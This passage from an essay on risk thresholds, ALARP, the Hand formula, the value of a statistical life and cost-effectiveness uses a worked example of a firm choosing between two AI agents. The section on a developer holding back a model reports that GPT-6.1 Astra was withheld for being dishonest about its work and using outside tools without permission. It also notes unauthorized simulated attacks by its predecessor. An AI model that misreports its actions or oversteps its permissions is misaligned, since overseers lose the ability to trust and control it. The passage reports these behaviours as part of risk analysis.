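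The numbers in use vary enormously, as the following limits from Koessler and colleagues and HSE show.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK industry | Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for most groups |
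| Major UK industrial site | Accident that kills 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

The gaps are widest for very large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, 100,000 times stricter. Part of the difference may come from scope, since a limit for a whole transport network has to allow more accidents than a limit for one tunnel, but scope could explain all of it only if the network were equivalent to 100,000 tunnels.

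Comparisons also go wrong when the units differ. The firm in the worked example handles 500,000 letters a year, so G's 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of disaster is 1 in a billion per letter. The firm would hardly call a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $200 million every year aviation-grade safety, even though the per-letter figure looks like the aviation standard. C's risk of 4 in a billion per letter also sounds tiny.

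A limit also has to specify which harms it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but anyone who compared the old debris limit with the new combined one would have thought the rules had become three times looser.

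### Where the numbers come from

Koessler and colleagues identify three main ways of arriving at a limit. One is to look at the risks people already take. HSE found that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that substantial groups of workers ordinarily accepted in any British industry, except for fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots. It made this the limit for workers and reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. The resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

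This method is flawed because people can put up with a risk without agreeing to it. A miner may have no other job to go to, or may not know how dangerous the mine is. Whether people choose a risk matters. By HSE's own figures, someone who spends five hours climbing alone every weekend has a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, but nobody would conclude that a factory may impose that risk on its neighbors.

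Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. The consulting firm Risktec reports that hazardous industries worldwide now generally regard 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public as the maximum risk. Copying saves effort and makes industries easier to compare, but it means applying numbers outside the context they were set for. HSE's limit for 50 deaths comes from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk from a cluster of industrial sites to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how industry uses such targets.

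Another problem with copying these limits is that they concern deaths, while the disaster in the worked example is a $200 million loss and a stolen customer database. An AI buyer cannot use a death rate from mining to work out how often it may lose its customers' records.

The third method, cost-benefit analysis, weighs an activity's harms against its benefits instead of borrowing numbers. Few regulators have used it systematically to set limits, but shipping regulators have. They calculated how much economic benefit aviation produces per death, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not include benefits such as scientific advances. The method also requires putting a price on harm, which is difficult and controversial.

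### As low as reasonably practicable

Many regulators set two limits on risk. They refuse risks above the upper limit and require no further precautions for risks below the lower one. Whoever creates a risk between the limits must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. For members of the public in Britain, this middle range runs from a 1 in a million to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year.

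The key case on the meaning of "reasonably practicable" is Edwards v. National Coal Board, in which the English Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE explains, the court held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. Under the usual reading, the owner may leave out a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure that costs slightly more than it saves is still compulsory.

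One can express this as a disproportion factor, the number of dollars an organization must be willing to spend to avoid one dollar of expected loss. In the worked example, G costs $1.2 million a year more than C and avoids $0.9 million of expected loss:

1.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.33

The firm may buy C if the factor is 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the factor is 3, it must buy G, even if G cost as much as $3.5 million a year. The calculation matters only if C falls between the two limits.

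The factor of 3 is only an illustration, and the lack of an agreed number is one of the main complaints about ALARP. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the principle vague, and HSE itself says the courts have given little guidance. A firm could choose a factor of 1.2 and buy C, or 1.5 and buy G, and defend either choice as reasonable.

HSE says most organizations never need the calculation. It expects them to start from recognized good practice, whatever the estimated risk. For example, a machine with dangerous moving parts needs a guard, even if somebody uses it for only a few minutes a week. This works well for machines that engineers have understood for a century, but less well for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced models, and warns that emerging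 safety practices may undermine established risk management. An AI buyer can still adopt a few obvious precautions, such as limiting which files an agent can open, but can't choose between G and C on good practice alone.

Other critics say that ALARP makes organizations too cautious and holds back innovation. The worked example shows how this can happen. In the cheaper arrangement from the previous section, G handles the tenth of the letters that need the full customer database, and C handles the rest without access to it. Using G for everything would cost $1.08 million more to run and avoid $0.54 million in ordinary incidents, but would not reduce the chance of disaster. The extra cost is twice the savings, so a factor of 3 would still require the firm to spend the money.

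A sensible reply is to vary the factor with the severity of the harm. The court in the Edwards case also said that cost should count for less when the risk is greater. The firm might therefore use a factor of 1 for ordinary incidents, which it can easily absorb, and 3 for the disaster. It would then no longer have to spend the extra $1.08 million on G, because the benefits would be only $0.54 million. If the firm had to choose one model for everything, it would still have to buy G. Compared with C, G avoids $0.6 million in ordinary incidents and $0.3 million in expected disaster losses. The weighted benefit is $0.6 million + 3 × $0.3 million = $1.5 million, which is more than G's extra cost of $1.2 million.

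The lower limit also restrains excess caution by marking the point where organizations can stop reducing risk. HSE points out that electricity kills about 1 in a million people a year but saves many more lives by providing heat, light and life support. A regulator that spent heavily to remove the last of that risk could easily do more harm than good.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

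At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds in several ways, including by estimated risk or by model capabilities. The leading developers chose capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which a model requires further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues found such thresholds in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm.

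They argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they directly concern harm to society. A very capable model may cause little harm if few malicious people can use it or if society is well prepared. Risk thresholds also let developers measure different dangers in the same units. A developer that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may unknowingly accept far more expected harm from one than from the other. A risk threshold also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

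A risk threshold is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk, and for advanced AI those estimates are very unreliable. Severe incidents are too rare to provide much data. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and criminals, so neither has all the information needed for an estimate. A general-purpose model can also cause harm in far more ways than anyone can list. Developers find it much easier to test whether a model can solve a set of virology problems than to estimate how many people will die because of it.

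Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A developer first sets a limit on harm. It then builds a risk model of the steps by which a capability could lead to disaster, and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer also uses the model to estimate how strong the safeguards must be. US nuclear regulators similarly use broad safety goals to decide what equipment a power station needs.

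An example with invented numbers shows how this works and how much the result depends on uncertain estimates. Suppose a model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a biological attack. Suppose also that 20 people a year would seriously try to build a weapon with the model's help, and that without safeguards it would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The added risk would be about 20 in 1,000, so safeguards would have to stop 95% of the attempts. If 200 people would try, safeguards would have to stop 99.5%. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. Because of such uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform decisions for now but not determine them. Crossing a risk threshold could, for example, oblige a company to notify its board or order more tests.

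To make it harder to deliberately produce a low estimate, they suggest dividing the work among experts. One expert could estimate the chance that an attacker acquires the materials and another the chance that the attacker can release the weapon, with neither estimating the total risk.

A buyer can turn a limit on harm into a test score in the same way. Suppose the firm in the worked example will tolerate at most four ordinary incidents a year, all caused by hijacking. It expects 1,000 hijacking attempts a year, and its other protections miss 20% of the attempts that succeed against the model. The success rate against the model can therefore be at most 2%, since 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4. G meets this limit with a rate of 1%, but C's rate of 4% is too high. The firm can check the score before it signs a contract, but it has to recalculate the limit if attacks become more common.

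### When a developer holds back a model

Capability thresholds are designed to require stronger safeguards when a model crosses them, but not necessarily to prevent its release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI responded with stronger monitoring and security, and released GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

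Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version for a different reason. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but did worse than the previous model on two kinds of alignment test, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was not reliable enough to release safely.

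Both faults concern how the model behaves, so a test of its abilities could have missed them. A more capable model may even score higher on such a test while becoming less trustworthy as an agent. For the firm in the worked example, an agent that uses tools without permission is a more immediate worry than one that is good at virology.

Jain also compares the model with its predecessor, much as Fischhoff and colleagues would recommend. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so customers would still have a model to use if it withheld the new one. But the older model may not be safe either. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the UK's AISI had just found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Requiring each model to be at least as safe as the last would prevent further decline but would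 not reverse one that had already happened.

The decision was also less final than some headlines suggested. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay, and Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to use the same underlying model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors could gain by releasing models that OpenAI would have held back. Investors had been reacting badly to safety worries, which makes it less convincing to call the announcement a publicity stunt, as Jackson expects some people to do.

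Giving the decision to a government would remove the company's commercial interest from it, but the risk would be just as hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a regulator would need much expertise to enforce limits on risk, and might have to produce its own estimates.

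## Weighing expected harm against savings

If the firm in the worked example simply adds up its costs, it will buy C, which is $0.3 million a year cheaper than G even after expected losses. This cost-benefit argument has three premises:

1. Harms have a price, so one can subtract them from savings.
2. The money saved does some good elsewhere.
3. The best option is the one with the lowest total of cost and expected loss.

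Anyone who accepts all three, along with the firm's figures, should prefer C. Most objections are to one of them. Some people hold that a life has no price. Others point out that the savings may go to shareholders, or that adding up everyone's gains and losses ignores whether the people who lose out consented.

### The Hand formula

American courts have used a version of this argument to decide who was careless. In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before.

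The judge, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the harm it would then do (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the harbor was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. The owner could recover only two thirds of the cost of the sinking from the other companies.

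Hand put no numbers into his formula. He used it to explain why no general rule could determine when an attendant may leave, since the danger is greater in a storm or a busy harbor. An AI buyer can also use it without numbers. An agent that reads mail from strangers needs more protection than one that only sorts internal memos, even if nobody can estimate P for either.

In the worked example, buying G instead of C is a precaution with a burden of $1.2 million a year. It reduces the firm's own expected loss by $0.9 million a year, so the formula does not require it on the basis of those losses alone. But the formula also counts harm to others. G lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, a drop of 0.15 percentage points. If the theft of the database would also cost the customers $200 million in total, G would avoid another $0.3 million a year of expected loss, and the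 total reduction would equal the burden. If it would cost them more, the formula would require the firm to buy G.

The formula gives better answers when a buyer applies it to one precaution at a time. For example, G could handle the tenth of the letters that need the customer database, while C handles the rest without access to it. Compared with using C for everything, this costs $0.12 million more to run and avoids at least $0.36 million in expected loss. The firm should clearly do this, but it would miss the option if it compared only "all G" with "all C".

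### The value of a statistical life

The firm can look up what it costs to fix a misdirected file, but it has no such figure for a death. Economists instead price the risk of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount of money people trade for small changes in their chance of dying, scaled up to one expected death.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains how economists derive the value of a statistical life (VSL) from wages. Suppose workers earn an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death. Each year, a group of 10,000 such workers receives $9.1 million in extra pay and on average one of them dies, so the VSL is $9.1 million. The figure reflects only how the workers value a small risk, and none of them would sell their life for that sum.

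The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current official value for transport policy as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the value each year as prices and real incomes rise.

A value of a statistical life (VSL) can show that a safety measure costs too much. Viscusi repeats an example from Stephen Breyer, a US Supreme Court justice, of a regulation that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million per life. Breyer calculated that someone who valued safety that highly would pay an extra $48,077 for a car that cut their risk of death by 5%. At $14.2 million per life, the same $100 billion could prevent about 7,000 deaths instead of 400.

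Weighing expected harm against savings also shows when a company has spent too little. General Motors (GM) sold cars with a faulty ignition switch and for years classed the fault as a matter of convenience. A recall would have cost about $100 million. At $9.1 million per death, the 13 deaths in GM's own count already came to $118 million. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the total to $455 million.

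In the worked example, C's advantage of $0.3 million a year would disappear if C added more than about a 1 in 47 chance of a death each year ($14.2 million ÷ 47 ≈ $0.3 million). A risk that large seems very unlikely for an agent that answers letters about parcels, but the firm would have to check if the letters were about medication.

The value of a statistical life will be too low if workers take dangerous jobs because they have no other offers or don't know the danger. The official figure also comes from people who received something in return for the risk, while a bystander usually gets nothing.

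### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known argument against pricing lives is the story of the Ford Pinto, a small, cheap car that went on sale in 1970. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) called it a firetrap and claimed that crashes had caused at least 500 burn deaths, and perhaps 900, among people who would not otherwise have been seriously hurt. The magazine also printed *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), a table from an internal Ford memo.

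| Item in the memo | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 × $200,000 | 36.0 |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 × $67,000 | 12.1 |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 × $700 | 1.5 |
| **Total benefit** | | **49.5** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | **137.5** |

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of the popular account of the Pinto is wrong. In that account, Ford left the car's fuel tank as it was after working out that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 a car to prevent them. Ford wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after Pinto production began, to argue against a rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was considering. The memo was about fuel leaks when cars roll over, as its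 heading states, but the Pinto's notorious weakness was in collisions from behind. The 12.5 million vehicles were those of all manufacturers, and the benefits were savings to society, not lawsuits that Ford would avoid.

The death toll was also much lower than the magazine claimed. NHTSA found 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after being hit from behind between 1970 and mid-1977, but did not establish how many of the victims would have survived without the fire. Schwartz found that Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on the road in 1975 and 1976 and were involved in 1.9% of fatal accidents with fire, though they did somewhat worse than other small cars in fires after rear collisions.

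A stronger bumper and a few other changes would have made the Pinto safer for about $9 a car. Schwartz thought it plausible that Ford rejected them mainly because of the cost, knowing that more people might die. A separate Ford document from 1971 recommended waiting until 1976 to add fuel-tank protection that cost $4 to $8 a car. The delay would save $20.9 million. So Ford probably did trade safety for money, although the famous memo is not evidence of this.

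The memo's arithmetic was bad in any case, because it valued each death at only about $200,000. NHTSA had calculated that figure in 1972, while Viscusi traces it to court awards, which mainly replace a family's lost income and put no value on the victim's wish to stay alive. With the rest of the table unchanged, the result reverses once a death counts for more than about $690,000. That is roughly $5 million in 2025 prices, around a third of the current official VSL, so the same analysis done with today's values would have supported the change that Ford used it to oppose.

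GM made the same mistake when one of its engineers valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs later argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi puts the benefit at $77 per car, using a value of a statistical life of $7 million.

Better arithmetic may not have helped either company in court. In the best-known Pinto case, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Viscusi tested how jurors react to such analyses by giving 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case in which a carmaker had declined to spend $40 million to prevent ten expected deaths. When the company had done no analysis, 85% wanted to punish it, and the median award was $1 million. When it had valued each life at $800,000, in line with a court award, the median was $3.5 million.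 When it had used the government's value of a statistical life, $3 million at the time, the median rose to $10 million.

Viscusi suspects that the higher value gave jurors an amount to exceed. He also argues that such verdicts led carmakers to stop analyzing safety at all, though he admits nobody has shown that this caused GM's neglect. The jurors may also have reasonably thought that a company that knows about a danger and goes ahead is more to blame than one that doesn't know. But if the law punishes only companies that analyze risks, fewer will analyze them. A firm that writes down its comparison of G and C takes a legal risk, but without a written comparison it can't notice that it has valued a customer's loss at almost nothing.

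### When the safer option costs lives

Safety spending can also increase risk. US airlines let a child under two fly free on a parent's lap, where turbulence or a crash can throw the child from the parent's arms. Requiring a child seat would make the flight safer, but the family would have to buy another ticket, and some families would drive instead, which is far more dangerous per mile.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated in *Archives of Pediatrics & Adolescent Medicine* in 2003 that compulsory child seats on planes would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the United States. If more than about 5% to 10% of the families switched to driving, the extra deaths on the road would outnumber those prevented in the air. Even if nobody switched, each dollar added to the price of a round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. An extra fare of $200 would therefore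 cost $1.28 billion per death prevented, or 90 times the current value of a statistical life (VSL). The Federal Aviation Administration decided in 2005 not to require the seats, partly because families might drive instead.

Waiting for a safer product can cause deaths in the same way. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the research organization RAND, modeled two policies for driverless cars. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the early release saved more lives under every combination of assumptions tested, in some cases more than half a million.

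Most of that gain comes well after the cars are released. If 40,000 people die on the roads each year and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving, those cars save only about 400 lives a year. The savings become large because the cars keep improving and because releasing them early means more people own one by the time the cars are very good.

Events since 2017 have not really tested the model, because driverless cars arrived mainly as taxis in a few cities, not as cars for sale to everyone. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, reported in 2025 that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries in 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, and the distance was too short to compare deaths, since human drivers in the US kill somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles. If the figure is about right,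 the cars were already much safer than the 10% standard when very few people could use them.

The model's weak point may be public trust. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a GM company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding the taxi business the following year. If one bad accident can end a program, releasing a barely adequate product early could delay the benefits.

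The same argument can favor model C. Suppose the firm has only $1 million to spend and now handles its mail with an old system that costs almost nothing to run but would cause 20 ordinary incidents a year. It can afford G for only half the letters, so it would have 11 incidents a year, one from G and ten from the old system. C could handle all the letters for $0.8 million and cause eight incidents, three fewer than if the firm insisted on the safer model.

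This argument works only if the alternative is worse. The self-driving cars in RAND's model were safer than human drivers from the first day, and families who skip a flight do drive instead. A firm that says its alternative is the old system should have to show how often that system fails and that the firm would otherwise keep using it.

### Cheaper and slightly worse

Health economists have studied a choice almost exactly like the one between G and C. They measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. They compare a new treatment with the existing one on a four-quadrant chart called the cost-effectiveness plane, with the change in health on the horizontal axis and the change in cost on the vertical axis.

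| | Health improves | Health declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs rise** | Accept if the gain is worth the price | Reject |
| **Costs fall** | Accept | Accept if the saving is large enough |

Replacing G with C belongs in the bottom right cell, which corresponds to the lower left (south-west) quadrant of the chart. The usual test is reversed there. *A Systematic Review of WTA-WTP Disparity for Dental Interventions* (Sendi, Ramadani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from dentistry with a threshold of $1,000 per unit of benefit. A treatment that adds benefit at $500 a unit passes because it costs less than the threshold, but one that gives up benefit to save $500 a unit fails because the saving is too small. A buyer who has learned to look for a low cost per unit will wrongly accept the second treatment.

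One formula covers both cases:

Net benefit = (threshold × change in benefit) − change in cost

The worked example already measures benefit in dollars of avoided loss, so the threshold is 1. Moving from G to C gives −0.9 − (−1.2) = +0.3, the same $0.3 million as before.

Switching to a cheaper option can save too little money to make up for the harm it causes. *Caveat emptor NICE* (Dowie, Kaltoft and colleagues, 2015) cites a drug-company-sponsored study of patients who take atorvastatin to prevent heart disease. Switching them to a cheaper statin would have saved €131 per patient, but each would have lost about 0.03 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or roughly 11 days of full health. That is a saving of €4,777 per QALY lost. A health service that has to pay €20,000 to produce a QALY elsewhere could not buy back the lost health with that money, so it should keep the better drug.

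Other trades look far better. In *Decrementally cost-effective health technologies in non-inferiority studies*, Darlington, Scarica and colleagues (2022) searched 4,975 studies and found 107 treatments and services that were cheaper and somewhat less effective than the alternative. Where the studies used QALYs, the savings ranged from €140 to €5 million per QALY lost. At €20,000 per QALY, €5 million buys 250 QALYs for other patients, while €140 buys less than three days of healthy life. Judging an option that is slightly worse but much cheaper therefore requires working out the ratio of savings to harm.

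Health services rarely make such trades on purpose. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, considers whether a new treatment is clinically effective before it considers value for money. Dowie and colleagues object that this order prevents a cheaper but slightly worse treatment from ever being considered. In their example, one treatment gains 2 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for its own patients, but its cost deprives other patients of 1. A second treatment loses 2 QALYs for its own patients but frees enough money to gain 3 elsewhere. Both leave the population 1 QALY better off, so a service that accepts the first has no health-based reason to refuse the second.

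### Whether losses should count for more

Most people value a loss and an equal gain differently. Economists compare a person's willingness to pay (WTP), the most they would give to obtain a benefit, with their willingness to accept (WTA), the least they would take to give it up. WTA is generally higher in surveys, although in theory the two should usually be close.

*A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities* (Wang, Yan and Li, 2025) covers 35 comparisons from health care. Willingness to accept (WTA) exceeded willingness to pay (WTP) in 29 of them, and the median ratio of WTA to WTP was 1.61. Earlier reviews cited by Sendi and colleagues found average ratios of 10.06 and 5.09 for health and safety, and 1.70 for health care alone. The ratio tends to be small when people can easily buy a substitute and large when they can't.

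If losses count for more than gains, the threshold line on the chart is steeper where health declines, which gives it a kink. Sendi and colleagues illustrate this with a multiplier of 2. With that multiplier, the $0.9 million of added harm from C in the worked example counts as $1.8 million, which is more than the $1.2 million saved. Net benefit falls from +$0.3 million to −$0.6 million, so the firm should keep G.

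The result changes at a multiplier of about 1.33, the same break-even point as for ALARP's disproportion factor. Of the 35 ratios that Wang and colleagues list, 22 are above that, so a firm that took its multiplier from this literature would probably reject C.

The surveys are weak evidence, however. The ratios run from 0.14 to 29.19, and both extremes come from Nigerian studies of services that prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. In the study with the highest ratio, 97.1% of the 104 patients answered the question about paying, but only five (4.8%) answered the one about accepting money, which is too few to base a company's policy on. None of the surveys concerned stolen data or AI agents.

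A loss multiplier also makes the choice depend on which model the firm already uses. If it uses G, moving to C counts as a loss, and the multiplier rules it out. If it uses C, moving to G means paying $1.2 million to gain $0.9 million, which isn't worth it. The disproportion factor doesn't make the choice depend on the starting point, because it gives extra weight to safety whichever way the firm switches. A firm that has neither model has to decide what counts as its starting point, and that decision may determine which model it chooses.

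Researchers disagree about whether public bodies should use a kinked threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest that cheaper, less effective care may need a higher threshold, and Sendi and colleagues recommend showing results with several multipliers. Viscusi raises a similar possibility for cars. A defect increases a customer's risk whereas a safety feature reduces it, so the ordinary VSL may be a minimum for deaths that defects cause.

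Dowie and colleagues accept that individuals dislike losses more than they like gains, but deny that a public service should do the same. A person who doesn't yet know which illness they will get should want the service to produce as much health as possible overall, and a stricter threshold for losses produces less. They also warn against basing policy on feelings. People care more about one identified patient who gains a full QALY than about 30,000 people who each lose a day of healthy life, although the 30,000 lost days add up to about 82 times as much health.

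Some critics reply that the experience of losing something can itself make people ill. Dowie and colleagues answer that an analyst should count that illness like any other harm, without a special multiplier. Other critics note that nothing guarantees the money saved will produce more health than was lost. Dowie and colleagues concede this, but respond that a health service also cannot say which patients lose out when it pays for an expensive new drug.

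The case for treating losses and gains alike depends on the savings doing good elsewhere. This is plausible for a hospital with a fixed budget, which can use $1.2 million saved on software to hire nurses. A private firm may instead pay the money to its shareholders, who were never at risk from the agent. The equal threshold is therefore easier to defend for a public body than for the firm in the example. But doubling the firm's own losses is a crude way to account for harm to its customers. The firm would do better to estimate that harm and add it to the table.

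### The objection from consent

Even with a complete table, cost-benefit analysis is open to the objection that it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, so a large enough gain for one person can outweigh a serious loss for another. The usual defense is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but they don't have to do it. Someone whose records were stolen may answer that they never agreed to run that risk to save the firm money.

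Suppose the firm has 100,000 customers and passes its whole $0.3 million advantage on to them. Each customer then pays $3 less a year but has an additional 0.15% chance each year that a criminal gets their records. A customer who would pay more than $2,000 to avoid the theft is worse off, since 0.15% of $2,000 is $3. Others may mind the theft less and prefer the $3. The firm has not asked its customers whether they would accept this trade, and it cannot work out from the average which of them would.

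Some people would not give up safety for any amount of money. Researchers who run willingness-to-accept (WTA) surveys call them "protesters", and Sendi and colleagues treated their answers as missing data and filled them in with statistical estimates. That is a sensible way to calculate an average, but rejecting the whole idea of selling one's safety is an answer, and replacing it with a dollar amount removes the objection from the data.

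If consent were always necessary, however, the firm could do nothing, because G also exposes customers to a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of disaster, and even a filing cabinet would carry some risk. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. A workable version of the objection has to allow some risks without individual consent and give a reason for excluding C's. One answer is that the firm could have afforded G, so C's extra risk was avoidable and served mainly to save money.

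Dowie and colleagues discuss a narrower version, in which patients have a right to keep a treatment they already receive. They reply that even if patients have this right, people who fall ill in the future have never had the better treatment, so nobody takes it away from them. The same reasoning would let the firm use C for new customers while keeping G for existing ones. The reasoning is less convincing in the firm's case, because new customers may well assume that the firm protects records as carefully as it always has.

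The firm could tell customers that a cheaper AI agent will handle their letters, and let anyone who objects stop the agent from accessing their records by paying a fee that covers the cost of using G. The difference in running costs is $12 a year for a customer with an average share of the letters. The number who pay would also give the firm a better estimate of how much its customers value their privacy than a survey of dental patients would, although some people who mind the risk will not read the notice, and others will feel that they should not have to pay to avoid it.

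## Rare disasters and unknown probabilities

In the worked example, the disaster adds only $0.4 million a year to C's expected cost, but a firm that could not survive a $200 million loss has reason to give the disaster more weight than that. The firm can decide how much more in several ways, which can lead to different choices between G and C.

### Risk aversion

Economists usually deal with this by averaging utility instead of money. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person or firm that receives it. The decision-maker multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, doubling a loss more than doubles the utility lost. Someone who values money this way is risk-averse, which means they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff.

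The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic curve in 1738, in a paper later translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). On this curve, losing half of one's wealth is equally bad for a rich firm and a poor one.

Suppose the firm has logarithmic utility and is worth $250 million. With the usual number of ordinary incidents, a year without a disaster costs $2.2 million with G and $1.6 million with C. A disaster costs another $200 million. In millions of dollars, the expected utilities are

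G: (1,999/2,000) × ln(247.8) + (1/2,000) × ln(47.8) = 5.51180

C: (499/500) × ln(248.4) + (1/500) × ln(48.4) = 5.51177

The firm is nearly indifferent between the options. To express the difference in money, one can calculate the guaranteed yearly cost that the firm would find as bad as each option.

| Firm's wealth | Equivalent certain cost of G | Equivalent certain cost of C |
|---|---|---|
| $220 million | $2.47 million | $2.68 million |
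| $250 million | $2.40 million | $2.41 million |
| $1 billion | $2.31 million | $2.05 million |

A firm with less than about $252 million in wealth should buy G and a richer one should buy C, although both face the same prices and risks. For the billion-dollar firm, the results are close to the plain expected costs of $2.3 million and $2.0 million.

The method fails for a firm worth less than about $202 million, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Such a firm would have to reject G as well as C, however small the chance of disaster. In practice, if the disaster happened, the firm would go bankrupt and leave part of the loss to other people.

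### Limits on the chance of disaster

A firm that can't put a value on its own ruin can still try to make ruin unlikely. The economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety first" rule for investors in 1952. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes the rule as minimizing the probability of disaster within a budget while requiring a minimum average result. Under this rule, the firm in the example would choose G if it could afford it, because G has a quarter of C's chance of disaster.

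A chance constraint is less demanding. It caps the probability of disaster, and the buyer then chooses the best option under the cap. A cap of 1 in 1,000 a year allows G and rules out C, as with the regulators' limits discussed earlier.

The usual objection to a hard cap is that it ignores how much the buyer could save by exceeding it. Suppose a third model has as few ordinary incidents as G and costs $1 million a year less, but has a 1 in 900 chance of disaster. The extra risk adds only about $0.12 million to the expected loss. The cap still excludes this model, and would even if it saved $10 million. A firm that turns down the $1 million is acting as if the disaster would cost at least $1.6 billion. Yet it would accept the same model with a risk of 1 in 1,001, which no available test could distinguish from 1 in 900.

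This objection is weaker if the disaster would destroy the firm, since the savings from earlier years would probably disappear too. A firm that could absorb the loss has less reason to treat 1 in 1,000 as a strict cutoff.

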